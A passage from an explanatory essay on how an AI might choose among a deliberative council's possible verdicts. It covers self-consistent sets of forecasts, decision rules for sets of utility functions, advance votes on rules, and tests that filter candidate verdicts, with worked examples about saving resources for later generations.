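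Every set has the empty set as a subset, so every strongly self-consistent set contains *f*(∅), the result when the oracle gives no answer. For the council, this baseline is 0.3. Heitzig's answer always includes 0.3, which the ranking could never select.

We can build the least set in rounds. Suppose the council reacts to a set of shares as it would to a forecast halfway between the lowest and the highest. The empty set gives 0.3. The subsets of {0.3} are the empty set and {0.3} itself, which give 0.3 and 0.216. The set {0.3, 0.216} has four subsets. The empty set and {0.3} give the same shares as before, {0.216} gives 0.120, and the two shares together give 0.165. Further rounds add shares ever closer to 0. If the answer must be an interval that includes its endpoints, it is every share from 0 to 0.3.

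Heitzig proves a general version of this result under three assumptions: outcomes change continuously with single-value forecasts, a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and the reaction to a set stays within the range of reactions to its members. The least interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent value that gradual correction would reach from there.

### How the baseline determines the answer

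The startup example breaks one of these conditions, because an imprecise answer unsettles the founder and pulls the chance of success towards the baseline of 0.4. The least set then contains the values from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some scattered higher ones, such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It includes the self-consistent value 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because the baseline is below the unstable value, 0.8, and the search therefore moves down to 0.1.

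Heitzig also describes an even-handed variant, which reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent value. For the startup, this set is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. Neither version gives the oracle anything to choose, and Heitzig leaves open which is the better answer.

For the council, the even-handed interval runs from 0 to 1 and rules out nothing. The least interval is more informative, but it depends heavily on what the council would decide without a forecast:

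| Verdict without a forecast | Least interval |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 |
| 0.49 | 0 to 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 only |
| 0.51 | 0.51 to 1 |

If the baseline moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the answer changes from allowing the AI to leave later generations nothing to requiring it to leave them more than half. The deliberators might see almost no difference between the two baselines.

Heitzig's rule favours neither high nor low numbers. If the founder asked about failure instead of success, the rule would give the mirror-image answer. But this symmetry doesn't ensure that people are treated fairly. The council's reaction map is also symmetric, since *g*(1 − *s*) = 1 − *g*(*s*), so a symmetric rule that had to name one candidate from the map alone would name Middle. That would be a poor reason to divide resources evenly, because the map doesn't show how later generations differ from people now alive.

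The predictor also has more to do under this rule than in a search for single verdicts. If shares are measured in steps of 0.01, there are 101 possible shares but more than 10³⁰ sets of shares, and the predictor may have to know how the council would react to each set. Allowing only intervals reduces the number of sets to 5,151. For verdicts with several parts, Heitzig shows that a finite family of shapes can approximate every convex answer (one without dents or holes), so the search is certain to end. But for a verdict made up of ten shares, the proof guarantees accuracy to within 0.01 only if the shapes' sides can face in more than 10³⁷ directions.

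### What can an AI do with a set of verdicts?

Heitzig acknowledges that the Scaffold releases a single output, whereas the rule gives a set. A founder who hears "0.10 to 0.90" can decide for herself what to do, but an AI that receives a set of utility functions needs another rule for choosing how to act. *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) notes that there are many ways to define such a rule.

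Suppose the three verdicts are utility functions that rate five possible actions as follows:

| Action | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything now | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Divide evenly | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Store everything | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Wait a year | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Destroy the resources | −10 | −10 | −10 |

*Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (2022) describes a strict rule and a permissive one. The strict rule accepts only actions that do at least as well as every alternative under all the utility functions. No action passes here, because a different action scores highest under each one. The permissive rule rejects an action only if some alternative is better under every function, so it rejects destroying the resources and accepts the other four. If utility is measured more coarsely, the strict rule is more likely to accept something and the permissive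 rule can reject more, but somebody has to decide how coarse the measure should be.

*E-admissibility* is an intermediate rule. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains for sets of probabilities, it accepts an option only if at least one member of the set ranks that option above every alternative. Applied to the three utility functions, it accepts spending, dividing and storing but rejects waiting, which none of them ranks first. Yet a cautious AI should perhaps wait. If it compares worst cases, waiting is the best option, scoring 7 against 4 for dividing evenly.

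Comparing worst cases requires a common scale for the three utility functions, and the branch councils don't have one. The strict rule, the permissive rule and E-admissibility don't need one because they compare actions within one function at a time. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) also reports that Seidenfeld argued against the worst-case rule for decisions made in several steps.

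The same review points out that under several of these rules, a smaller set of probabilities leaves fewer acceptable options. The same is true of utility functions, so the designers' choice between Heitzig's two variants affects what the AI may do. Suppose each share in the reported interval represents a utility function that prefers results closer to that share. With the interval from 0 to 0.3, every function rates 0.3 above anything higher, so the AI can set aside at most 0.3. With the interval from 0 to 1, it can set aside any share. If it minimizes the greatest distance between its choice and any share in the interval, it sets aside 0.15 with the first interval and 0.5 with the second.

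A set is most useful where its members agree. All three utility functions reject destroying the resources, and they might also agree on preventing waste or keeping good records. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that when several utilities compete, we have to give up the assumption that any two options can be ranked. It criticizes the usual methods of collecting human preferences because they force people to choose even between options they can't compare. On this view, a set that contains Low and High may describe the deliberators more accurately than a single winner.

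Heitzig suggests a similar use of sets in safety checks. A system with a range of estimates for the probability of harm could release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision, depending on the highest estimate. But deferring also has consequences. If stored food spoils while the AI waits, neither people now alive nor later generations get it.

### Approving the rule in advance

If the deliberators' authority is the reason for consulting them, a rule that the designers choose alone needs some other justification. One solution is a vote, held before any forecast exists, in which the people the designers plan to emulate decide whether the AI should use the least set, the even-handed set or the lowest predicted harm. This vote would really take place, so the AI wouldn't have to predict it. As with a ranking principle written in advance, the voters couldn't easily favour a particular candidate,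 but they would also lack the deliberators' long reflection.

Someone might therefore approve the lowest-harm rule without noticing that its definition of harm ignores people now alive. The designers could first show voters worked examples, including the jump in the least interval when the baseline moves from 0.49 to 0.51. Many voters would probably object to that jump.

Idealized deliberators would understand the rules better, but then the AI would have to predict their approval, and a forecast could influence that approval. They might also work out which candidate each rule selects. Voting on the rules would then amount to voting on their results, as with Koray's self-selecting rules. For example, members who wanted High would support the lowest-harm rule that defines harm as later generations running out.

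Approving a rule is also different from approving its result. Two neighbours who agree to arbitration have a reason to accept the decision even if one of them thinks it is wrong. Similarly, deliberators who approved the least-set rule might have a reason to accept a low share for later generations. But their consent wouldn't show that they judged a low share to be best, and indirect normativity defines the AI's goal by what they judge best.

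### Ranking only the verdicts that pass a test

The deliberators keep more of the decision if a fixed test removes some candidates and they rank the rest. Suppose the test rejects any verdict that gives later generations more than a 50 percent chance of running out of essentials. With the invented probabilities above, Low fails and the deliberators rank Middle and High. If the test also protects people alive now, High fails too, and only Middle remains, so the deliberators have nothing to rank.

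The main gain is protection against the worst result. On the invented panel, a forecast can make any of the three win if a quarter of the members follow it. Once the test has removed Low, a forecast can still determine whether Middle or High wins, but it can't produce the result that leaves later generations with nothing.

If Low's supporters prefer Middle to High, removing Low can also change the winner from High to Middle, as it did in the repeated rankings. The designers may have meant only to exclude a disastrous verdict, but their test would also have affected which of the two acceptable verdicts won. Comparing verdicts in pairs could avoid this on the invented panel, but not when the majority's preferences form a cycle.

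A test takes less authority from the deliberators if it rejects only outcomes that the designers would refuse whatever the deliberators concluded. It should also apply to a verdict's consequences rather than to the verdict itself. If the deliberators discovered that later generations would have plenty without any savings, a rule against saving nothing would still reject Low, while a rule against leaving people without essentials would allow it. The designers also need a fallback in case every candidate fails, such as limiting the AI to a narrow list of actions that people have already approved.

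The designers can also apply a fixed rule after the ranking, only to settle what the ranking leaves undecided, as they might to stop the regress. This respects the deliberators' settled view better than a test that comes first, but it gives no protection if they firmly prefer a disastrous verdict. The designers could add a narrow test before the ranking to block such a verdict, but this would mean overruling the deliberators in exactly that case.
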